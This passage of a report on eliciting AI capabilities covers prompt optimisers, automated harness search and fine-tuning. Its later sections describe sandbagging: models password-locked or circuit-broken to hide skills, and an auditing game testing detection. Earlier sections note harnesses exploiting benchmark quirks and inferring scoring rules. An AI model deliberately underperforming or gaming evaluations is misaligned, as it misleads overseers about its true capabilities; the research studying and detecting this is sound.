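OPRO's best-known result has a similar weakness. On GSM8K, its prompt scored 80.2%, against 71.8% for the stock human prompt "Let's think step by step". The inventors of that phrase had picked it as the best of at least nine hand-written candidates, using an older model from another company, while OPRO could test up to 1,600 candidates on the target model itself. On a second Google model, text-bison, OPRO's lead over the best human phrase shrank to about 4 points.

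Prompts found by software can transfer just as poorly to a different model. Automatic Prompt Engineer found a longer variant of the step-by-step phrase that raised an older OpenAI model's GSM8K score from 40.7% to 43.0%. When Yang and colleagues tried both phrases on PaLM 2-L, the variant scored 58.8%, 13 points below the original human-written phrase.

Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) made a more demanding comparison in *DSPy*, their paper on a toolkit of the same name for building systems out of language model calls and optimising their prompts automatically. With GPT-3.5 on the GSM8K test set, worked examples bootstrapped by the model gave 72.9%, and examples with the dataset's human-written reasoning gave 72.4%. The tie is impressive because the software needed only questions and final answers. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, an agent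 scored 33.0% with examples that Khattab and colleagues had adapted from earlier researchers. It scored 31.0% after one round of bootstrapping and 39.0% after a second.

None of these papers reports how long the human prompts took to write. They showed that software could replace a quick human attempt, which was useful to know in 2022 and 2023, but they did not compare software with a careful human attempt.

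### Where the gain comes from

Evaluators learn more from asking how much an optimiser adds to what any competent tester would already do. The most direct test of this is a Stanford team's paper, *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025). The team started from HELM, a benchmarking framework whose public leaderboards typically test every model with one fixed prompt. They ran six models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, o3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B) on seven benchmarks. Three covered general reasoning, science and maths, and four were medical.

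Each model was tested on each benchmark with five kinds of prompt. The first was HELM's own prompt. The second put the same instruction into DSPy's template, which labels the inputs and outputs, and the third also asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The fourth and fifth kept the reasoning step but used an optimiser to add to the prompt. The fourth used random search to choose bootstrapped examples, and the fifth used MIPROv2. Both optimisers used only training data.

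| Prompt | Average accuracy | Extra tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 60.5% | 0 |
| Structured template | 61.4% | 138 |
| Template with step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% | 164 |
| Optimisers (average of the two) | 66.3% | 1,741 and 1,816 |

Asking the model to think step by step accounted for 4.8 of the 5.8 points between the first row and the last, while the optimisers accounted for 0.1. That technique was already standard advice in 2022, and it added 26 tokens to the template.

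With the best prompt for each model, scores rose by about 6 points on average, with gains ranging from 2.3 points for o3 Mini to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B. The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations based on a patient's notes, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with HELM's prompt. With the best prompt for each, Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7%. Some of the other reversals are small enough to be noise, but the loss of a 13-point lead is too large for that. O3 Mini was the only one of the six models that already reasoned before answering, so a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning had put the other five at a disadvantage.

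The averages hide some large gains and losses. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, random search raised GPT-4o's score from 67.6% with plain step-by-step reasoning to 71.1%. GEPA, which Aali and colleagues tried on only this one of the seven benchmarks, raised it to 73.2%, but did worse than plain step-by-step reasoning on four of the six models. MIPROv2, using only 35 training questions and 35 validation questions, lowered Llama 3.3's score from 68.5% to 56.5%, well below even its score with HELM's prompt.

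The study added reasoning first, but an optimiser that started without it might have found it anyway, so crediting reasoning with the gain might seem unfair. This happened in Khattab and colleagues' experiments, where two rounds of bootstrapping raised a bare question-and-answer program from 25.2% to 61.7% on GSM8K. The examples in the resulting prompts contained reasoning in the space meant for the answer. However, optimisers don't reliably discover reasoning. When Aali and colleagues removed the reasoning step on MedCalc-Bench, Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% across the baseline and both optimisers, compared with 21.7% with the step included.

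The study ran each optimiser only once, so we can't tell how much a result depends on luck in the search. It also capped answers at under 200 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning, and most of its tasks were multiple-choice or had short answers. On a test of following precise instructions, run only with Qwen3 4B, step-by-step reasoning raised the score from 65.4% to 75.3%, and the two optimisers tried there added about 3 more points.

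### Tests on newer models

Most leading models now reason before they answer, so they should resemble o3 Mini more than GPT-4o, and optimisers should find smaller improvements. Two studies from late 2026 mostly support this.

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested four kinds of optimiser on qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and compared them with a hand-written prompt. On a financial analysis task, the unoptimised prompt scored 0.667, the hand-written prompt 0.669 and the most reliable version of their own search 0.666. GEPA made no real difference either. Another version of their search began by editing the prompt to suit the model's supposed weaknesses, and in three runs its score fell to about 0.13.

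Yang and Li did find one clear gain, on the same task with OpenAI's gpt-6, where GEPA raised the score from about 0.70 to 0.84. Part of the new prompt reconstructed the scoring rules, which GEPA had inferred from feedback on failed attempts. Deleting that part lowered the score by 0.035, so about a quarter of the gain came from learning the scoring rules and the rest from clearer instructions about the analysis. Many of their comparisons used only 20 test examples, which is too few to show much about any one task.

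*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., 2026) reports a larger test, with six optimisers, eight models and 559 test puzzles. Four of the models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3% to 33.9%. No optimiser helped GPT-5.6 Luna, which wrote about 1,500 tokens per move under the starting prompt, and adding bootstrapped examples cut its score from 31.7% to 23.2%.

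Flash Lite wrote only about 14 tokens per move, so the contrast fits the idea that models that already reason at length have less to gain. But GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also answered briefly and neither improved significantly, so how much a model benefits evidently depends on more than whether it already reasons at length.

### When search should help

Yang and Li suggest predicting this from the reason the model is failing. A prompt can fix failures of format or misunderstood instructions, like the misread dates in the email example, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks or raise an output limit that is too low for the answer. When they cut the limit to 150 tokens, all the optimisers scored equally badly. On hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GEPA wrote notes on chemical notation and physics, but the test score didn't improve.

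Evaluators who optimise a prompt can still underestimate a model if they leave the output limit too low. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three optimisers on HotpotQA with a limit of 200 tokens. Exact-match accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points. But the new prompts made the model reason before writing its answer in the required format, and between 14% and 47% of responses hit the limit before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, this problem went away and accuracy rose further.

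Longer prompts are not reliably better. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyses the edits several optimisers made. Edits that added complexity tended to go with worse results in maths and on questions that require combining several facts, while edits that asked for step-by-step work tended to go with better results on logical tasks. These are correlations, but *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a case consistent with the first. An AI agent acting as the optimiser added mathematical tips to a prompt for competition problems. Accuracy rose from 60% to 66.7% on the training problems but fell from 51.1% to 50.2% on the validation problems. The agent recorded the lesson and spent the rest of the run removing things.

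Search should therefore help an evaluator most when the starting prompt is crude, the task has unstated conventions, the model doesn't already reason by default, and there are enough development tasks to distinguish a good prompt from one that scored well by chance. The prompt it finds may suit only one model. Lesort and colleagues gave Flash Lite's winning chess prompt to seven other models, and five got worse. Anyone comparing models with optimised prompts would need to run a separate search for each model.

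### Against skilled prompt writers

Recent studies compare optimised prompts with human-written ones a little more fairly than the early studies did. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports that optimised prompts for scientific reasoning beat prompts its authors wrote by hand following current best practice. They call the work preliminary, and it covers two benchmarks and four models. On qwen3.8-flash, by contrast, Yang and Li's hand-written prompts did as well as the optimised ones, but so did the unoptimised prompt. Lesort and colleagues deliberately used a minimal starting prompt and were not trying to beat an expert.

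No experiment described here gave experienced prompt writers a fixed number of hours, the same development set and the same number of test runs as the software. Until one does, I think the claim that optimisers beat experts is plausible for particular tasks but unproven in general.

People who build AI products have mostly stayed with manual work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed deployed agents and found that 34% used prompts written entirely by hand, 45% used prompts that people drafted with a model's help, and only 9% used an optimiser. The teams interviewed said they preferred methods they could control and understand. These choices are weak evidence about which prompts score higher, since a business may reasonably accept a slightly lower score for a prompt its staff can read and repair.

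### What the search costs

An optimiser run takes little time and money when the tasks are short. Khattab and colleagues say theirs take minutes or tens of minutes and a few thousand runs of the program. The most expensive run in the Stanford study cost less than $10, and Lesort and colleagues spent about $800 on 141 optimisation runs and all the associated testing. GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100 attempts per benchmark with Qwen3 8B, most of them to score candidates. OPRO used far more. A full run of 1,600 prompts, each tested on about 260 maths problems, comes to roughly 420,000 model calls, although the run that found "Let's do the math!" did so after only about 12,500.

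Human hours are harder to compare, because none of these studies counts the time people spent preparing the optimiser. METR spent a day or two prompting the raw version of GPT-4 in its 2024 experiment, which even at modest wages costs much more than $10. But an optimiser also needs someone to write a scoring program, collect tasks with known answers, and check that the winning prompt doesn't just exploit the scoring rules. The Stanford team gives 50 examples as the intended minimum for random search and 200 for MIPROv2, whereas a person can write a decent first prompt after reading five.

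The balance changes again for the long agent tasks that matter most in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues allowed at least 5 million tokens per attempt on their main benchmarks. If each attempt used that many, a GEPA search on even its smallest budget could use about 9 billion tokens, and that is for searching over prompts alone, not the whole harness.

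## How AI agents build harnesses for other models

A prompt optimiser can add an instruction to count "next Friday" from the date of the customer's email. A program around the model can do the counting itself. The model only has to copy out the customer's words, and the program then works out the date with a calendar function and prints it in the right format. Automated harness search looks for programs like this. A builder model writes the code, and the program calls a target model whose weights stay fixed.

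An agent building a harness can change any part of it, not just the prompt, but this makes failures harder to explain. If a harness drops an important note from memory, the wrong answer may appear forty steps later, and neither the score nor a short summary of the run would show the cause. The full logs would, but testing one harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of them. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier optimisers worked from at most about 30,000 tokens at each step.

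### The search loop in Meta-Harness

Meta-Harness, which came out in March 2026, gives the builder a folder of files to search instead of a summary. The system first runs the target model in a few existing harnesses on a development set and saves the code, scores and complete logs. The builder, a coding agent (Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6), uses ordinary command-line tools to search the files for the reasons earlier harnesses failed, then writes one or more new ones. A quick check removes programs that crash, and a separate script scores the rest on the development set and adds the results to the folder for the next round.

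A typical run tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. The leading harnesses then go through a final test, whose results the builder never sees. There may be several leaders if the search scores harnesses on short prompts as well as accuracy, because it then keeps every harness that no other harness beats on both.

In one search log, the builder was working on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work on which the best starting harness scored 64.4%. Its first two candidates combined bug fixes with a new prompt that told the target model to clean up after itself, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The builder compared them, attributed the drop to the prompt they shared, and concluded that the target model had been deleting things it still needed. A candidate with the old prompt and one set of the bug fixes scored 63.3%.

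After six candidates in a row scored below the starting harness, the builder kept the existing code and added a command that listed the installed languages, tools and files. The new harness put this list in the target model's first prompt, since agents usually spend their first two to four turns finding this information. This harness became the best candidate of the run. The builder worked much as people do under METR's procedure, reading failed runs and trying to isolate the causes, although it read a median of 82 files per round.

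People still write the builder's instructions, including what it may change and what counts as success. Lee and colleagues found that rewording these instructions affected the search more than changing the number of rounds or candidates did. They recommend running a few short searches just to debug the instructions.

### What Meta-Harness gained

The first experiment was on text classification. The target model, GPT-OSS-120B, saw labelled examples one at a time and then labelled new ones. The three datasets involved predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of a chemical reaction from its product. The search tested 40 candidate harnesses. The chosen harness averaged 48.6% on the held-out test sets, compared with 40.9% for Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), the best of the hand-designed harnesses.

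Most of the 7.7-point gain came from the legal dataset, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On the chemistry dataset, the new harness did slightly worse than ACE. ACE was also a weaker baseline than it sounds, since putting all the examples into the prompt scored 40.8%. The new harness instead listed every possible label, showed the most relevant example of each, and then paired similar examples that had different labels.

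Lee and colleagues also tested how much the logs mattered. When the builder could see only the earlier code and scores, the median candidate scored 34.6% on the development set. Adding summaries written by a language model barely changed this (34.9%), but giving the builder the raw logs raised it to 50.0%. The median candidate with logs beat the best candidate without them. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) also reports that the builder did better with raw records of failures than with heavily summarised ones.

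Other search methods did much worse than Meta-Harness with the same number of candidates. GEPA's best harness scored 40.2%, below the 44.2% from a control that sampled candidates independently and kept the best. However, the budgets matched only in the number of harnesses tested, and Meta-Harness's builder could read far more text between tests.

The second experiment gave models access to more than 500,000 solved maths problems and asked the builder to find a good way of retrieving relevant ones. The builder produced 109 candidates using a development set of 250 problems. The winning candidate sorted each new problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or everything else, and used a different retrieval rule for each. On 200 unseen problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, it raised average accuracy across five models from 34.1% to 38.8%.

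That gain is relative to no retrieval. A standard keyword search of the same problems added 3.4 points, so the automated search contributed the other 1.3. Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, but the search had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the winner. The comparison did not include a human expert.

### Did the search use the test tasks?

Lee and colleagues searched for a harness and scored it on the same 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, which they state openly, so their results are development scores. With Claude Opus 4.6, the final harness reached 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built harness it extended. That 1.7-point lead is only about one and a half tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the final harness reached 37.6% and the best hand-built harness 35.5%. Another hand-built harness, ForgeCode, had a reported score of 81.8% with Opus 4.6, though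 Lee and colleagues could not reproduce it from the public code.

Lee and colleagues defend the choice because 89 tasks are too few to split and human teams also tune their harnesses on this benchmark. That makes the comparison with those teams reasonably fair, but it doesn't show that any of the harnesses would keep its lead on new tasks. The researchers also checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, which can reveal a memorised answer but can't detect whether a harness just happens to suit these 89 tasks.

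Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran AHE, the search method that had helped GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2, on a corrected version of the benchmark. When the search had no access to the tasks' own tests, three models averaged 68.2% with the starting harness and 67.4% with the one AHE produced. Using the same budget for five separate attempts at each task, and having the model select one, gave 72.3%. The harnesses also generalised poorly to tasks outside the search.

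Five rounds is a short search. A good harness can also be reused without extra compute, whereas repeated attempts use more compute on every task. Wang and colleagues also found that search clearly helped on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, where rewriting the harness for each game beat repeated refinement with a fixed harness by 80%. Those games give detailed feedback and leave much more room for improvement.

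Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to identify the sources of gains from harness search. They removed the parts of each new harness that exploited quirks of the benchmark, and separately gave the old harness as much computation as the new one used. In 21 settings with significant gains, quirks accounted for 54% of the improvement on average and extra computation for 14%. In one extreme case, a Meta-Harness run produced a 503-line program that solved every development task without calling the target model, so the score may not measure that model's capability. In software repair, they detected little or no overfitting, but two of the five improved harnesses still did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

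Harnesses seem to transfer better to tasks that resemble the ones they were tuned on. Meta-Harness's lead over ACE shrank from 7.7 points to 2.9 on nine classification datasets that the search had not used. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that when Meta-Harness tuned harnesses on either of two secure-coding benchmarks, they scored below the untuned baseline on the other. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a harness tuned on three system optimisation tasks helped with other tasks of that kind, even with a different model, but showed no clear benefit on unrelated tasks.

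### Strong builders and weak targets

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what they call strong-to-weak scaffolding, in which the builder is much stronger than the target. Their four benchmarks test theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know and want. For example, if Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and Ben moves them while she is out, a model might have to predict where she will look.

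The builders received 195 of the 3,900 questions (5%) with answers, and tested their harnesses on these about five times on average as they worked. Qian and colleagues ran 72 searches with different builders and coding tools. The target model in 57 of them was GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 0.488 with only a plain prompt.

The best harness raised this to 0.912, and the paper's headline increase from 0.49 to 0.91 refers to that single run. The average over all 57 runs was 0.763, well above the 0.619 that the larger GPT-5.4 scored without a harness. Picking the best of several runs is a reasonable strategy, because scores on the 195 questions closely predicted the final scores.

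Most of the techniques were ordinary. All 57 harnesses forced the answer into a format that the scoring program could read, and 54 identified which benchmark a question came from and adjusted their approach to match. Only three took a vote among several answers. More than half (31) moved some of the reasoning into fixed code. This worked best on BigToM, where the answer depends on whether a character saw something change. A program can find the sentence with that information and apply a rule to get the answer, and the best harness got every BigToM question right.

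For comparison, people designed a harness called UserHarness for this kind of question. With the same target model, it scored 0.939, higher than any of the automated harnesses. Its advantage was on the three benchmarks whose questions are harder to reduce to rules. On inferring people's goals from their actions, for instance, UserHarness scored 0.98 and the best automated harness scored 0.84. Qian and colleagues don't say how long UserHarness took to design, so we don't know how much human work it took to outperform the automated harnesses.

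The builder's strength mattered more than the number of tests it ran. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the builder, average scores rose from 0.711 at low reasoning effort to 0.856 at the highest setting used, while the number of tests was almost unrelated to the final score. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* similarly found that a cheaper builder allowed more rounds but produced worse harnesses.

Stronger target models gained less from the harnesses. Gemini 3.5 Flash started at an average of 0.761, and the best builder raised it to 0.923. But on two of the four benchmarks, where it was already doing well, the harnesses lowered its score on average. So a harness that helps a small model in an evaluation may lower a better model's score.

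### Searched harnesses against commercial agents

*HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with widely used hand-built harnesses. It tests two automated methods against four production agents on six benchmarks covering customer service, everyday apps, online shopping, web research and two kinds of programming. Every harness ran the same target model, GPT-5.4-mini, with the same tools and limits. Each automated search used about 100 tasks per benchmark and 15 candidate harnesses, and the final scores come from about 200 other tasks, with five attempts at each.

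HarnessFlow resembles Meta-Harness but has a more systematic way of choosing which candidate harness to revise. It arranges the candidates in a tree and picks one of the top five at random. The pick is weighted towards high scores, with some weight given to harnesses that the builder has revised less often. The builder, Codex running GPT-5.5, also gets a library of 21 ready-made components.

| Harness | Average score | Average cost per task |
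|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 58.6% | $0.45 |
| Claude Code | 61.7% | $0.45 |
| OpenHands | 62.6% | $0.40 |
| Hermes | 64.3% | $0.56 |
| Codex | 64.8% | $0.56 |
| Meta-Harness | 65.5% | $0.35 |
| HarnessFlow | 69.5% | $0.23 |

HarnessFlow had the highest average on every benchmark. Its lead over the best production agent ranged from 0.8 points on hard programming exercises to 6.7 on SWE-bench Verified. When the target was the stronger GPT-5.4, HarnessFlow averaged 83.6% across three of the benchmarks and Claude Code averaged 80.9%. Codex did better than HarnessFlow at online shopping, however.

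This is better evidence than the Terminal-Bench result because the test tasks were new, but it still compares specialized harnesses with general-purpose ones. The search adapted a harness to each benchmark using about 100 practice tasks, while the production agents were not adapted, and Claude Code had to run a model from another company. A fairer test of people against software would give an engineer the same practice tasks and 15 tries. Hong and colleagues also appear to have run each search only once, so the spread they report comes from rerunning one finished harness and excludes variation between searches. That variation could be considerable, since the method's average on three benchmarks fell from 79.3% to about 74% when they changed how it balanced high-scoring candidates against neglected ones.

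The costs in the table don't include the search. Testing the starting harness and 15 candidates five times on each of 100 tasks takes 8,000 attempts. At $0.23 each, that would cost around $1,800 per benchmark, plus the builder's usage. The prompt searches in the Stanford study cost less than $10. Some newer methods need fewer attempts. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports 67.7% on development tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, after 391 attempts, while Meta-Harness peaked at 61.5% after 1,400.

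*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the finished harness to each new task, using records of similar tasks from the search. It scored 0.806 on Terminal-Bench, compared with 0.722 for Codex, the strongest of the fixed harnesses. The benefit carried over to some other benchmarks but not all.

### Human builders on the same job

Unlike the other studies, *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) also had people build agents, under roughly the same conditions as the models. Its seven tasks imitate work a business might commission, such as checking invoices against contracts or answering an airline's customers. Builders have to ask a simulated client what is needed, explore the client's systems and write an agent, which is then tested on new cases. They get no official score during development and have to devise their own tests.

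Each model builds every agent three times, and the main score counts only the worst of the three results on each case. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored highest, at 59.1%. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 33.3%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero because it could not reliably produce a working agent.

Each task's human baseline came from two attempts by people who had not written the task, with a flexible four-hour limit. Srivastava and colleagues compared these attempts with the average of three successful builds by Claude Opus 4.8, which had up to three hours.

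| Task | Human attempts | Human average | Opus 4.8 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for compliance | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from sales records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
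| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Across the seven tasks, people averaged 0.58 and the model 0.54, which is close to a tie given that each task had only two human attempts, often with very different scores. The model's average counts only its successful builds, which favors the model, but the people could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8 as an assistant. The comparison is therefore between a person working with the model and the model working alone. It doesn't measure how unaided engineers would have done, and it didn't include Opus 5, the strongest builder on the main score.

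People uncovered 83% of the client's requirements, while the best model, Opus 5, uncovered 65%. Models were also poor at testing their own work. In 65% of builds that included self-improvement, the agent reached a nearly perfect score on tests the builder had written, often after two or three rounds. The median test set had fewer than eight examples. In Opus 4.8's builds, self-improvement raised scores on the builder's own tests by an average of 16.9 points, but raised held-out scores by 3.2 points.

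This weakness matters more when evaluators are building a new evaluation of a dangerous capability than when they already have a benchmark with a reliable scoring program, as in the HarnessFlow experiments. For a new evaluation, someone first has to define success and write enough tasks to measure it.

### The spread on Terminal-Bench

Although harness search can change scores this much, METR found no clear difference between its own harnesses and Claude Code or Codex. Public results on Terminal-Bench 2 also contrast with METR's finding. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for Claude Opus 4.6 ranging from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in the harness from Meta-Harness. For the 20 models with results in at least three harnesses, the median gap between best and worst was 13.6 points.

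Part of the explanation is that the gap between the best and worst of many harnesses is bound to be larger than the typical gap between two. Of the ten harnesses that Lee and colleagues list for Opus 4.6, half scored between 69.9% and 75.3%. METR compared one pair of general-purpose harnesses for each model, while several teams on the leaderboard had tuned theirs to Terminal-Bench.

The two sets of results agree on Claude Code. It scored lowest of the ten with Opus 4.6, below Terminus 2 (62.9%), a harness from the benchmark's developers, and METR had found that it gave Opus 4.5 no advantage over a simple loop. The results for Codex are harder to reconcile. GPT-5 scored 49.6% in Codex and 35.2% in Terminus 2, whereas METR's data slightly favored Triframe over Codex, perhaps partly because Triframe is more elaborate than a basic loop.

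The leaderboard is also not a controlled experiment, because entries can differ in their prompts, versions and budgets, as Guo and colleagues caution. The harness from Meta-Harness took in a median of 755,000 tokens per attempt, compared with about 79,000 for Terminus 2. Terminal-Bench sets a time limit for each task. Terminus 2 ran out of time on 18.2% of attempts with Opus 4.6 and the Meta-Harness one on 7.9%, so some of the spread in scores reflects which harnesses finish in time.

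More controlled comparisons show smaller differences. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared several harnesses using the same models and tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Harnesses like these may look equally good with a generous token budget, but under a tight one, the harness that uses more tokens would run out first and make the same model appear less capable.

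## Fine-tuning as elicitation, and tests with hidden capabilities

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can bring out a skill that none of the testers' prompts would elicit. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on worked examples, which makes similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. With either method, a higher score alone doesn't show whether training uncovered an existing skill or taught a new one.

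### Bringing out or teaching

Reinforcement learning on language models usually rewards good answers while penalising the model for straying from its original behaviour. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from the known solution to this tradeoff:

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here p₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training, q(y) is its probability afterwards, R(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

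Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that was right 1% of the time becomes right 99.6% of the time, and one that was right once in a billion attempts becomes right about once in 45,000. In practice the second model would probably gain nothing, because training can only reward right answers the model produces, and it would almost never produce one.

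Li and Liu use the term "accessible support" for the behaviours that a model can practically produce within a limited budget. Elicitation makes those behaviours more frequent, while capability creation adds new ones. The type of training alone doesn't determine which happens. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may add new behaviours, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the original model may only amplify existing ones. The distinction also depends on the budget. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of giving at least one right answer in 100 attempts. A tester who allows 100 attempts might therefore conclude that the model already had the skill, even if a tester who allows only one might not.

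Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model takes in during training. For each training example, they record how badly the model predicts the answer just before learning from it, and subtract how badly the finished model predicts answers to new questions:

EDL = the sum of (ℓᵢ − L) over all training examples

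Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples, both in bits. Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both end up always right. If one stops guessing after 3 examples and the other after 2,000, their totals are 3 bits and 2,000 bits. Their accuracy is the same before and after training, but the second model had far more to learn.

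Even this measure needs careful interpretation, because the first few examples may only teach the model how to format its answers, so that it absorbs information without gaining any skill. A single example can also sometimes eliminate many possible rules at once, and Donoway and colleagues develop the measure on toy models. But the distinction between eliciting a skill and teaching it matters in practice, because someone with little data or money may be able to bring out a dangerous skill that is already present, whereas teaching it would take more of both.

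### The usual tests

Evaluators mostly rely on simpler signs. One is a large improvement from very few examples, which seem to contain too little information to teach the skill. This sign can mislead evaluators if the task is repetitive. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which researchers fine-tuned models on one transcript of a successful game of tic-tac-toe. Most of the models then scored close to 100%, because the opponent always responded in the same way and the models could repeat the moves.

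Weak demonstrations avoid part of this problem. If a model trained on a weaker model's answers outperforms the weaker model, the extra skill can't have come from copying those answers. Testers can also look for transfer to tasks unlike the training examples. If training on chemistry questions improves a model's answers about history, the training probably removed a general obstacle, such as a habit of answering in the wrong format, rather than teaching the model history.

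### Locking a capability away

Testers can't tell whether any of these methods has found everything an ordinary model can do, because nobody knows the model's true capability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding capabilities on purpose. They trained a model to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password and compared the result with the model's score when given the password.

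The researchers locked several open models with about 7 billion parameters so that they hid their ability in programming, maths, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution.

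Training on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the models' scores above Llama 7B's own. But their scores often stayed far below what the password unlocked, no matter how many demonstrations they trained on. This result weakened the evidence from some real evaluations of the time, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for weapons and hacking skills, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

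Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a kind of task that had not been locked worked much less well.

When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good demonstrations but could check answers, they used reinforcement learning. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, but did worse in maths. The weak model that the locked model imitated was very bad at maths, so the locked model produced few right answers to reward during training.

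A lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually shallow, which could weaken these results, so Greenblatt and colleagues also trained some tiny models from scratch with the lock in place. These models could still be unlocked, but needed two to four times as much data.

### Circuit-broken models in *The Elicitation Game*

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tests a wider range of elicitation methods and a type of locked model whose hidden capabilities are harder to elicit. Standard password-locking trains a model to give a weaker model's answers unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers instead adapted circuit-breaking, a safety technique that disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to process a forbidden kind of request. In their locked models, it disrupts the activity that would produce a good answer unless the prompt contains the password.

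The study focuses on prompting and activation steering, and compares both with fine-tuning. As the model runs, activation steering adds a set of numbers to its internal activations to push its output in a chosen direction.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the actual capability of both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models, but steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's hidden capability. Combining methods also seemed to help. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

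A tester who checked their prompts only on multiple-choice questions would have had good reason to trust them, but would then have underestimated the circuit-broken model's programming ability. Success on one kind of task is weak evidence that a method will work on another, even when the capabilities are hidden in the same way. The recommendation also depends on access, because testers can't fine-tune a model that its developer only lets them prompt.

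### Trying to catch models that hold back

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, by a model or by its developer. AISI and its collaborators tested whether auditors could both detect and undo it. Taylor and colleagues describe the exercise, in which a red team prepared two password-locked models and three harmless ones. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. The red team also gave three of the models unusual behaviors to draw suspicion or confuse the detectors.

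The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80, during which it could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | What the red team did | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Locked it to imitate a weaker model on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Locked it on hacking tasks only, and added double negatives | 93% | 49% |
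| Baobab | Added double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Made it switch languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Padded a small model with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules rewarded extreme probabilities, so the team probably overstated its confidence, but it had still cleared Cedar, a sandbagger, and accused all three harmless models. Yew was harmless but looked bigger than it was, so the blue team expected it to outperform a small model and became suspicious when it didn't.

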